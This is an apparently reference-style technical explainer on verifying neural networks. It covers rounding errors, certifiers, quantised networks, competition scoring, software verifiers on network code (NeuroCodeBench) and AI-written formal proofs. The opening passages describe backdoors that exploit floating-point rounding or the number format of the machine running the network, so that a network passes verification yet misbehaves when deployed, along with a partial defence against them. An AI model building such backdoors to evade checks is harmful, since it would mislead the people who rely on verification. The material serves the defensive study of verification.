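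Enormous weights would look suspicious, so Zombori and colleagues also spread ω over 20 or 50 layers as a product of smaller weights. With 20 layers, weights of about 6.5 are enough to reach 2⁵⁴. This version still fooled MIPVerify with all three solvers in at least 92% of the networks at ω = 2⁵⁴, and in every network with a larger ω.

Zombori and colleagues defend against this by randomly changing every weight by up to a billionth of its size before verification. The change had no measurable effect on accuracy, but it stops the two large numbers from cancelling. About half the time, this disables the switch. In one network where the switch still worked, MIPVerify then found the backdoor for 98.3% of the test images. They expect other numerical attacks to get past this defence.

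In 2025 Attila Szász and colleagues built backdoors that, as Murray describes them, respond to the machine running the network instead of to a particular input. The trigger can be the order of addition or the number format. For example, (2³⁰ + 1) − 2³⁰ equals 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic and 0 in 32-bit, so a neuron that computes it can detect the format. Such a network could pass testing and verification on one machine and then behave differently on the customer's. Careful rounding inside the verifier doesn't solve this problem if the verifier assumes the wrong machine.

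### A verified certifier

Rounding matters both when the network runs and when the verifier does its calculations. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) addressed rounding in the verifier in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. They wrote a Lipschitz-based certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that the code meets a formal definition of robustness. The certifier uses exact fractions, so its own calculations have no rounding errors.

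Tobler and colleagues also found serious flaws in an earlier certifier by Klas Leino and colleagues. In one test, they repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a digit classifier and doubled those in the next. This leaves the network's function unchanged, but a bug made the older certifier compute a Lipschitz constant that was far too small. It reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a Euclidean distance of 1.58. Among the 10,000 test images, they found adversarial examples for 8,682 that the certifier had certified as robust.

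A second bug made the certifier certify any output whose class scores were all equal, at any distance. A third error came from rounding, which made it compute a Lipschitz constant of 0 for networks with very small weights.

The older certifier's algorithm was also unsound in principle. It used power iteration, which approaches a matrix's Lipschitz constant from below, so stopping early gives a value that is too small. The verified certifier uses Gram iteration, which approaches the constant from above, so it can stop after any step and still have a sound bound. For the first layer of the example network, where the true constant is √2 (about 1.41), successive steps of Gram iteration give 2, 1.68, 1.54 and 1.48.

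The verified certifier therefore rules out design errors, coding errors and rounding errors in the certificate's calculation. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that its proof still assumes the network itself runs in real arithmetic.

Murray tested whether the remaining gap between the proof and the running network matters. On three ordinary networks running in 32-bit arithmetic, he found false certificates only at distances of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. At the distances people normally certify, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found none. Rounding errors in these networks were smaller than the certificates' safety margins.

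He then modified the networks as an attacker might. In the digit classifier, he added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing over the reals, but 32-bit floats near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so rounding discards much of the original signal. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes to a clothing classifier and a CIFAR-10 classifier produced at least 204 and 370 false certificates, respectively.

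These experiments suggest that if a developer trains a network normally and runs it in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding is unlikely to invalidate a proof over the reals at the usual distances. But someone who receives a network from an untrusted source cannot rely on such a proof.

### Accounting for the network's rounding

Jia and Rinard reject the idea of verifying a slightly larger distance to allow for rounding error because, without a proven bound on that error, nobody knows how much larger the distance has to be. They also considered solving the mixed-integer program with exact fractions. This would probably be slow, and the results would be valid only for a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, which no common library provides.

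A verifier can avoid exact arithmetic by rounding outward. It stores every number as an interval and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact result. Murray calls this an established remedy for a verifier's own rounding errors and names PyRAT as an example.

The verifier has to widen the intervals further to cover the network's rounding as well. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) does this in GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. GPUPoly moves each term in a sum to the next representable number in the unfavourable direction, which covers every possible order of addition. The method comes from Antoine Miné's 2004 work on finding floating-point errors in programs. It doubles the memory GPUPoly needs, more than doubles the number of operations, and prevents GPUPoly from using the standard libraries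 for fast matrix arithmetic.

FMIPVerify, published in 2024, adapts mixed-integer programming so that the proofs hold for floating-point networks. According to Murray, its tests used images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of those in his own experiments.

Murray's method keeps the speed of Lipschitz certificates. Rounding can move a network's output by a fixed amount even if two inputs are almost identical, so the running network has no useful Lipschitz constant. The method therefore keeps the constant L of the real-number network and adds a separate allowance E for rounding. For each competing class, it checks

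margin > L·ε + E

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin itself. E has to cover every input within distance ε, because rounding errors may be larger at a neighbouring input than at the original. The method also has to prove that no number in the calculation becomes too large for the format. A developer can get a smaller E by running the network on the test images in 64-bit arithmetic beforehand and measuring how far the 32-bit results differ.

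The table compares certified accuracy with this measurement against GPUPoly's:

| Images | Murray, real numbers | Murray, 32-bit | GPUPoly, real numbers | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Clothing | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
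| Characters, 47 classes | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

Murray's method took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a graphics processor. The 32-bit figures for GPUPoly come from a modified version that underestimates rounding errors. The original 32-bit version certified at most 0.02% of images on four of the five networks. It certifies so few images because it adds an allowance for rounding error for every product, and these allowances accumulate in wide and deep networks. The comparison favours Murray's method in one respect, because all five networks were trained to have small Lipschitz constants.

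CIFAR-10 was the exception among Murray's results. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers involved, and a CIFAR-10 image has many more values than an image of a character. The distance to be certified was also smaller, so E was large compared with L·ε. The size of the network was not the reason, since the network for 62 kinds of characters has the same design but lost far less.

The number format matters even more. Neither tool lost any certificates to rounding in 64-bit arithmetic, but neither could certify anything in 16-bit arithmetic, which is common on AI hardware. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier itself is an unverified Python program. The theory also doesn't cover combined operations or special-purpose hardware that doesn't follow standard rounding.

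### Quantised networks

Another option is to run the network in arithmetic that a verifier can model exactly, such as the small integers of a quantised network. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, define a fixed-point format by its total number of bits b and the number f after the binary point. Every number has the form

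n / 2^f, with −2^(b−1) ≤ n < 2^(b−1)

where n is an integer. The format also needs a rule for rounding and a rule for overflow, which occurs when a result is too large.

Suppose the example network stores each number in 8 bits, with 6 after the binary point. The available numbers run from −2 to 1.984375 in steps of 1/64. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, y is 2 over the reals, which is out of range. If overflow is set to the largest available number, y becomes 1.984375. If overflow wraps around, y becomes −2, which violates y ≥ 0, a property that holds over the reals.

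With only 5 bits after the point, the range grows to almost 4 and the problem disappears. Every sum in the network is then exact. Each input has 65 possible values, so running the network on all 4,225 input pairs could prove the property. Testing every input doesn't work for larger networks. If each pixel of a 784-pixel image can move up or down by one brightness level, there are about 10³⁷⁴ possible images. Alsmann and colleagues prove that verification remains NP-complete with a fixed number of bits.

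Integer arithmetic helps verification mainly because addition gives the same result in every order, as long as no running total overflows. Two machines that follow the same rules for rounding and overflow therefore always produce the same result.

Quantising a finished network produces a different function, so a proof about the original does not carry over. For example, rounding a weight of 0.0371 to the nearest multiple of 1/32 gives 0.03125, a change of 16%. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, note that ignoring such errors has led to wrong conclusions about networks. They verify the quantised network directly with an SMT solver that represents each number as a string of bits, and propose three techniques to make this more scalable. This representation can reproduce the machine's arithmetic exactly, including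 how it handles overflow, but the solver must reason about the individual bits of every multiplication and addition.

An integer encoding keeps each number as a single variable. For example, dividing an integer v by 32 and rounding down gives the integer q that satisfies

32q ≤ v ≤ 32q + 31

Both inequalities are linear, so an integer programming solver can use them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*, apply integer programming to quantised networks. Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, encode the network's exact bit-level behaviour as a mixed-integer program. On most benchmarks, their tool solved significantly more problems than bit-level SMT solvers, and it took about a tenth of the time on problems that both could solve. However, mixed-integer solvers usually compute in floating point, so their answers can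 be inexact even when the encoding is exact.

Jia and Rinard suggest a related design for networks that run in floating point. If every neuron value is a multiple of s0 and every weight is a multiple of s1, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of s0·s1. As long as the rounding error is less than half of s0·s1, rounding the result to the nearest multiple removes the error.

### How the competition judges counterexamples

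Even a counterexample can depend on the machine used to check it. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP allowed small violations of the specification, which could make a true property appear false. In the example network, allowing x1 to be 1.0001 instead of 1 gives y = 2.0002, which seems to refute y ≤ 2.

Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. The input of a counterexample has to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and check the output. There are two ways for a counterexample to earn full points:

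- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and tools that reported the property as proved receive a penalty.
- If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the counterexample goes into a separate class, and the other tools receive no penalty.

The second class exists because a tool may find a real counterexample whose output ONNX Runtime rounds to the other side of the boundary. But it also allows two contradictory answers to earn full points. Suppose the property is that y stays below 2.00005. The example network satisfies this property, so a tool that proves it gets 10 points. A tool that submits the input (1, 0) as a counterexample also gets 10 points, because the output is exactly 2 and misses a violation by only 0.00005.

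Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. Using the same software for every check makes the verdicts reproducible, but ONNX Runtime also rounds, so its output can differ from the real-number value that most verifiers reason about. Very close to a boundary, the verdict may still depend on how the network is run. The organisers say the rule cannot define a valid counterexample independently of the implementation.

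## What happens when software verifiers are run on network code?

A network written in C has a fixed number format and a fixed order of additions, so a software verifier can in principle prove properties of the network that actually runs. Manino and colleagues tested this with NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs from late 2025. The programs range from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, eight software verifiers returned the correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong verdict on 3%, and no verdict on the rest.

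### How the benchmark works

Each program's inputs can take any value in a permitted range. The program runs the network code on them and calls an error function if the output violates the property. The verifier has to decide whether any permitted input leads to that call. If none does, the program is safe. There are 450 safe programs and 462 unsafe ones.

Manino and colleagues needed to know every verdict in advance, and used different methods for different programs:

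- For mathematical functions, activation functions and networks that approximate a polynomial, they tested every possible 32-bit input.
- They built other networks so that the answer follows from the design. These include the networks that encode logical formulas (SAT ReLU) and Hopfield networks, which repair errors in a pattern of signs.
- They translated 333 properties from VNN-COMP 2022 into C. For the unsafe ones, they ran the known counterexamples on the C code and dropped two properties whose counterexamples no longer worked. For the 125 safe ones, they had to trust network verifiers that assume real arithmetic.

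One group consists of networks with a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 1, so running the network once at the centre of the permitted inputs is enough to prove a bound on its output in real arithmetic, however wide the layers are.

### Results by tool

The eight tools were the versions entered in SV-COMP 2024, with the settings their developers had chosen for it. Each had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program. In the table, a false proof is an unsafe program reported as safe, and a false alarm is the reverse:

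| Tool | Correct "safe" | Correct "unsafe" | False proofs | False alarms | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but a tool that always answered "unsafe" would have been right 462 times. ESBMC's result is more impressive, with 162 correct verdicts and no incorrect ones. All the researchers work on ESBMC, though they did not change it for this study.

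Most of the wrong verdicts are false alarms, which waste a developer's time but don't make a tool unsound. The ten false proofs are more serious, and all came from PeSCo on SAT ReLU networks, where it gave no correct verdicts.

Many false alarms arise because a verifier has no definition of functions such as the exponential. CBMC lets most of these functions return an arbitrary number, sometimes within a plausible range, so its counterexample may rely on a value the real function never produces. But CBMC also raised 24 false alarms on SAT ReLU networks, which don't use these functions. When Manino and colleagues ran networks on the inputs CBMC had reported, the outputs did not violate the property.

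In nearly a third of the cases without a verdict, the tool stopped within seconds, because many tools reject programs with features they don't support. 2LS stops when it finds a function from a built-in list, and CPAchecker stops at `memset`, a standard C function that fills a block of memory. Part of the low success rate therefore comes from missing features rather than from the difficulty of the proofs.

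### Adding the mathematical functions

The obvious remedy is to give the verifiers C code for the missing functions. Manino and colleagues tried this with two libraries, MUSL and CORE-MATH. Only 180 of the 912 programs call such functions, but the totals for all eight tools on all programs changed as follows:

| Library added | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 793 | 225 |
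| MUSL | 716 | 95 |
| CORE-MATH | 718 | 103 |

The libraries more than halved the number of wrong verdicts, though they also reduced the number of correct ones. With MUSL, CBMC's false alarms fell from 121 to 25, while its correct verdicts fell only from 371 to 354. The paper calls the improvement minor, but the drop in wrong verdicts matters more than the drop in correct ones if people are going to rely on the tools.

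Other tools got worse with MUSL. PeSCo's wrong verdicts rose from 10 to 45, and CPAchecker's from none to 17. 2LS, DIVINE and UAutomizer no longer gave a verdict on any program. ESBMC, which already uses part of MUSL internally, lost 15 correct verdicts and raised three false alarms. Supplying a library means the verifier doesn't have to guess what a function returns, but it gives the verifier more code to analyse.

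### From single functions to whole networks

Without the added libraries, the average tool did much better on parts of networks than on whole ones:

| Category | Programs | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers, with 2 to 10 inputs | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Lipschitz networks | 108 | 9.8% | 0% |
| SAT ReLU networks | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
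| Polynomial approximation | 96 | 6.6% | 0% |
| Hopfield networks | 80 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Controllers from VNN-COMP | 296 | 3% | 0% |
| Probability density, from VNN-COMP | 35 | 0% | 0% |

Across the first three categories, 30% of the verdicts were correct, compared with 5.5% for whole networks. CBMC gave 257 of the 312 correct verdicts on whole networks, including all 80 on the controllers. Four tools solved none of the whole networks.

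ESBMC solved 16 of the 108 Lipschitz problems, but it proved safety only for networks with four neurons per layer, which have at most 77 parameters. On wider networks, it solved problems only by finding counterexamples. The Lipschitz argument proves the same kind of bound with one run of the network, but it needs the Lipschitz constant, and ESBMC is given only the C code.

ESBMC solved all 12 SAT ReLU networks with five logical variables, four of the 12 with eight, and none of the larger ones. The networks it solved have at most 706 parameters. Dedicated network verifiers have solved similar problems with up to 100 variables, although they could assume real arithmetic.

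### Why one dense layer is hard

A fully connected layer with 64 inputs and 64 neurons takes only a few lines of C:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < 64; i++) {
    float sum = b[i];
    for (int j = 0; j < 64; j++)
        sum += W[i][j] * x[j];
    h[i] = fmaxf(sum, 0.0f);
}
```

A bounded model checker such as CBMC or ESBMC handles it in three steps:

1. It unrolls both loops. Their limits are fixed, so it needs no loop invariant, but the code becomes 4,096 multiplications, 4,096 additions and 64 ReLUs.
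2. It translates each operation into a formula about individual bits. To multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers, the formula has to multiply their 24 significant digits, add their exponents and round the result. To add two numbers, it first has to line up their digits. Each operation can take a thousand or more logic gates, so the layer can produce a formula with millions of them.
3. A solver searches for input bits that satisfy the formula and violate the property.

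The weights make the second step harder. Multiplying by a power of two, such as 2 or 0.5, usually changes only the exponent and needs very little logic. A trained weight such as 0.0371 has no short binary form, so most of the multiplication logic remains.

Verifiers can handle much larger ordinary programs partly because they can ignore most of the code. A technique called slicing removes every line that cannot affect the property being checked. This is why adding the mathematical libraries made little difference to the 732 programs that don't use them. In a dense layer, however, almost every product can affect the final output, so slicing can remove very little.

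Branches can also simplify a program. After a test such as `mode == 3`, the verifier can treat `mode` as 3 on that path and discard code for the other modes. The layer above contains no such test. Its loops always run the same number of times, and each ReLU restricts a sum of 64 products without fixing any single input.

The solver also cannot simplify the arithmetic as a network verifier would. Linear bounds work well on the small example network because the two x2 terms cancel. In floating-point arithmetic, each addition rounds, so the terms may not cancel exactly. A solver that has to be exact must therefore keep all the operations.

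For larger networks, the verifier may run out of time before it finishes writing the formula. On SAT ReLU networks with more than about 6,000 parameters, ESBMC timed out after using very little memory. Manino and colleagues believe it was still processing the program and had not yet started the solver, which needs more memory.

A 2023 study by Magalhães and colleagues examined much simpler code. Software verifiers could not prove that different matrix multiplication algorithms give the same result for inputs larger than 10 × 10 × 10, and the researchers used testing instead.

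### A harder problem than network verifiers solve

The problems translated from VNN-COMP allow a rough comparison with dedicated tools. The contest's network verifiers had already given verdicts on all 331 of them, while the software verifiers solved 80. An earlier 2024 comparison by Matos and colleagues also found that software verifiers timed out more often than network verifiers.

However, the network verifiers could treat every operation as exact, while the software verifiers had to reproduce every rounding step. Because the two groups differed in both arithmetic and method, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two or show how software verification methods would perform on networks over the reals. That would require testing both groups with the same arithmetic.

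On these networks, the extra precision rarely changed the answer. Of the 208 properties with counterexamples over the reals, 206 also had a working counterexample in C. But this comparison doesn't cover properties that hold over the reals and become false because of rounding.

The choice of tools also limits the conclusion. Manino and colleagues left out some verifiers because of licences, limited floating-point support or installation problems. The eight they tested did not include Astrée, the abstract interpreter used on aircraft software. The results are therefore much stronger evidence about bit-level solving than about abstract interpretation, which network verifiers have already adapted successfully.

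### Progress since 2023

Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues (2023) published the first version of NeuroCodeBench, a benchmark with 32 networks and 607 properties. All six software verifiers they tested gave many wrong verdicts relative to the number of correct ones. About half of the "unknown" verdicts were timeouts on the larger networks.

The benchmark then became part of SV-COMP 2024. According to Beyer and Strejček, the competition has a training phase in which the organisers run the tools and share the results so that developers can fix bugs before the final evaluation. Wrong verdicts on the neural network programs fell sharply that year, and several developers told Manino and colleagues that they had fixed bugs in response to the benchmark.

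To see the longer trend, Manino and colleagues ran older versions of ESBMC on NeuroCodeBench 2.0:

| ESBMC version | Correct verdicts | False proofs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 10 | 73 |
| 2021 | 211 | 34 | 81 |
| 2022 | 421 | 234 | 81 |
| 2023 | 436 | 210 | 85 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 | 0 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 | 0 |

The 2022 and 2023 versions gave the most correct verdicts, but a faulty implementation of k-induction, a method for proving properties of loops, also made them report hundreds of unsafe programs as safe. The fall from 436 correct verdicts to 162 was therefore an improvement. Nobody noticed the fault until the first NeuroCodeBench, whose known answers exposed it.

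NeuroCodeBench 2.0 entered SV-COMP in 2026, but the competition does not score its programs separately. SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks* (2026) puts them in a category with other floating-point code. That category has 429 unsafe programs, fewer than the benchmark's 462, so it cannot contain the whole benchmark.

ESBMC had the highest score in the category, 1,009 out of 2,371 points (SV-COMP, 2026). CBMC scored −785 and Pinaka −351. Verifiers earn two points for a correct proof and one for a correct alarm, but lose 16 for a false alarm and 32 for a false proof. CBMC must therefore have given at least 25 wrong verdicts. Neither CBMC nor Pinaka had an active team in 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what their developers could have fixed.

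Manino and colleagues report that some tools improved on the neural network programs in 2026, but less than after the first benchmark. ESBMC eliminated its ten false proofs but solved only half as many programs as the year before. Developers can probably fix wrong verdicts and missing functions much faster than they can make bit-level solving work on large layers. To handle large layers, Manino and colleagues plan to adapt branch and bound and linear bounds from network verifiers to floating-point arithmetic.

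## How large are the largest verified networks and programs?

The NeuroCodeBench experiments showed that general-purpose software verifiers can prove properties of only very small networks. People have verified a flight-control program of 132,000 lines and image classifiers with up to two billion parameters by using methods suited to each. These sizes are not directly comparable, because lines and parameters measure different things and the proofs cover different properties.

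### Units of size

Lines of code are a rough measure of a program's size, since a line of C may contain one bracket or a long formula, and a compiler may turn it into many machine instructions or none. They are useless for measuring networks, because a larger layer doesn't need more lines. The C code for the 64-neuron layer in the previous section has six lines, and a layer of 4,096 neurons could be written in the same number.

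People measure a network's size by its number of parameters, which are the weights and added constants. But this number is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has 138 million parameters. Its first layer has only 1,792 of them, because it applies the same 64 small filters at each of 224 × 224 positions in the image, but it contains 3.2 million ReLUs. A dense layer near the end has 103 million parameters and only 4,096 ReLUs.

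The two-level lattice networks in VNN-COMP 2026 are an extreme example of how parameter counts can overstate a network's complexity. Ladner and colleagues list networks with up to 67 million parameters, but each is built from at most 64 linear functions of two inputs, which take only 192 numbers to write down. The remaining parameters only select functions and compute minima and maxima.

The difficulty of verification depends as much on the property being proved as on size. As the small example network showed, a smaller input set can make every ReLU stable, which leaves the verifier with no cases to split. A large network can therefore be easier to verify over a small input set than a small network over a large one. Similarly, proving that a program never crashes usually takes much less work than proving that its answers are correct.

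### Verified programs before 2026

The operating-system kernel seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that its proof of functional correctness took about 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, or 23 for each line of C. The work took about 20 person-years, roughly 11 of them on the proof of seL4 itself and the rest on methods and tools that other projects could reuse. The proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct.

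CompCert removes the first of these assumptions for the programs it compiles. Xavier Leroy reported in 2009 that it took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Rocq (then called Coq), including the compiler itself. CompCert takes programs as input, so its theorem covers every program in a large subset of C, however long.

Astrée analyzed a much larger program than either, but proved a weaker property. In 2003 it proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, a program of 132,000 lines of C, has no run-time errors. The analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. Nobody had to write lemmas for the proof, but Astrée's developers had designed several of its abstract domains for this family of programs.

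### Proofs written by AI

The seL4 proof took more than two person-years per thousand lines of C, and hardly anyone had the resources for one like it. In 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, reduced this work by having the language model Claude write the proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the result for 123 open-source libraries.

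The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running code on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each of its tests has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes the input to the library. The test fails if the program crashes, so it already defines a property to prove. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 entry points that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. Rocq's kernel, the small core program that accepts or rejects each step, checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks.

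Claude's proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Georges Gonthier's Rocq proof of the four-colour theorem has about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. A line of C usually compiles to several instructions, so Claude probably wrote far more proof for the same amount of code than the seL4 team did, even though it proved a weaker property.

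A parser typically reads its input a few bytes at a time and runs the same loop on each piece, so one loop invariant can cover an input of any length. This helps a proof cover every input under 64 MB, even though the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

OpenNET reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. For one piece of software, the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format, Claude proved both that the code doesn't crash and that it follows the published standard.

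The guarantees cover only particular entry points, and a library may have other functions that no test reaches. They also assume a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget, running on a model of Linux and of RISC-V, a relatively simple processor design. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove.

Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, not RISC-V. Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 have begun to verify x86 binaries. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof in Lean, another proof assistant, that covers a program's execution from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. The program includes glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems.

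Much of the difficulty comes from glibc. Before the first line of a simple C program runs, glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl, the smaller C library in Anthropic's project, does on RISC-V. Even for comparing two strings, the function that glibc selects for Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the one in musl has 14 instructions and four jumps.

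Under the x86 theorem, every run either crashes during glibc's start-up or ends in the specified way. The theorem assumes one specific type of processor and no interference from outside the process. Leip presents it as a research preview, with one meaningful security property proved so far.

*Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents verified the Signal messaging protocol's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proof covers a small test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of Signal's library. Kohli and Chaudhuri put the proof at over three million lines of Lean, and EconoTimes puts it at about 6.5 million, perhaps because they counted different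 parts of the project.

| Program | Size | Property | Inputs covered | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A340 flight control, 2003 | 132,000 lines of C | No run-time errors | All sensor values within stated ranges | 80 minutes of computation, plus the development of Astrée |
| seL4, 2009 | 8,700 lines of C | Functional correctness | All system calls and interrupts | About 20 person-years |
| CompCert, 2009 | 42,000 lines of Rocq, including the proof | Compiled code behaves like its source | Every program in a large subset of C | About 3 person-years |
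| OSS-Fuzz entry points, 2026 | 239 programs, with about 18,000 instructions in OpenNET's example | Normal exit, no crash or memory error | Every input under 64 MB | A few weeks |
| Signal test program, 2026 | One compiled program | Core cryptographic protections | One-to-one sessions and messages | At least 3 million lines of AI-written proof |
| x86 program with glibc, 2026 | One compiled program | Runs that get past start-up end as specified | Every run on one type of processor | About six weeks, including the x86 model |

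### Why AI helped so much with software

A language model can write proofs without anyone having to trust it. If a step is wrong, the proof checker rejects it and the language model tries again. Leip points out that nobody needs to read the finished proofs, so their enormous length does little harm. People still have to check the theorem statement and the processor model, but these are much shorter, and one processor model can be used for many programs.

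The work also divides well, because contracts let people verify one function at a time. The total length of the proof then grows roughly in proportion to the amount of code, so ten times as much labour can verify about ten times as much software. The scarce resource used to be labour, which AI has made cheap.

Many proofs also resemble earlier ones. For CertiRocq, a verified compiler for Rocq's own language, experts had spent several months proving that one transformation preserves a program's meaning. A language model used their proof as a template and finished the proof for a related transformation in 94.5 hours. Its proof has about 6,000 lines, compared with 4,200 for the experts' proof.

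A third advantage is that programmers usually have a reason to expect ordinary code to work. The programmer who wrote a parser, for example, had some argument in mind for why an index stays within its buffer, even if nobody wrote it down. A model can often recover this argument from the code's names, comments and structure. When it can't, the cause may be a bug, which is probably why these projects found so many.

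The OSS-Fuzz tests also supplied a ready-made property. For most other properties, someone has to write the specification. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifying and modelling the system. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells such services, but other projects support their point.

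*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes a large attempt to verify CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. Python has no precise written specification to start from. AI agents copied CPython's functions into Lean line by line, compared each copy with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and then proved theorems about the copies. The result has 613,318 lines of Lean and 18,898 theorems and lemmas, and covers 4,071 functions, or about 16% of CPython.

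These theorems are weaker evidence about the running program than proofs about compiled code, because a theorem about a copy may be false of CPython if the two differ on an input that no test tried. The project still produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for errors that let ordinary Python code crash Python or corrupt its memory.

### Networks in the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,618 problems on 553 networks across its two tracks. Ladner and colleagues give the sizes and time limits, from which the following selection comes. Where the limit varied between problems, the last column shows the average:

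| Network | Parameters | Property | Input values that can change | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | The aircraft returns to its target state | 6 | About 30 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules for the scores of each manoeuvre | 5 | About 2 minutes |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Local robustness | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
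| Networks for databases and video streaming | 33,000–37 million | Limited prediction error, and larger outputs for larger inputs | 1–308 | About 2 minutes |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | The image shows a vehicle at the requested distance | 5 | About 17 minutes |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | Local robustness | From one pixel to all 150,528 values | 20 minutes |

The quadrotor network is the smallest in the table, but the property proved for it is one of the strongest. The proof covers a whole region of states and guarantees what the aircraft will do over time, not only the network's next output. The proofs for the largest network cover only small changes to single photographs, which is one of the weakest properties in the table.

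Many of the larger networks have very few inputs. Each image generator takes a requested distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier must prove that the estimate is close to the requested distance. The image has up to 64 × 64 pixels, but only the five inputs vary, so a verifier can divide that five-dimensional space into small boxes, as it can for ACAS Xu.

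The 18 VGG-16 problems show how much the input set matters for a single network. Because the first layer's filters are small, changing one pixel affects at most nine positions per filter. With 64 filters, at most 576 of the layer's 3.2 million ReLUs are unstable. The change spreads further in later layers, but most of the early computation stays constant. If all 150,528 colour values can change, every ReLU in the first layer may be unstable.

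Memory also becomes a problem. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has about 100,000 neurons, each of which depends on most of the image. Storing the bounds for all of them as linear expressions in the input values would take more than 40 gigabytes. Most tools in the competition ran on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, so a verifier has to process the neurons in batches or use looser bounds.

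Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues verified VGG-16 in a limited sense in 2020, before the competition. They proved robustness for sets of images that lie on a short stretch of the line between a photograph and an adversarial version of it. Only one number varied within each set, although the network has 138 million parameters, so a reader learns very little from the statement that someone has "verified VGG-16".

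### Transformers and language models

Transformers in the competition are much smaller than the convolutional networks. The two vision transformers for CIFAR-10 have two or three layers with three attention heads each. The team behind the verifier α,β-CROWN proposed them and deliberately made them shallow and narrow. It also replaced layer normalisation, which rescales values by an amount that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which after training uses fixed amounts and is therefore linear. The networks classify only about 60% of unchanged images correctly.

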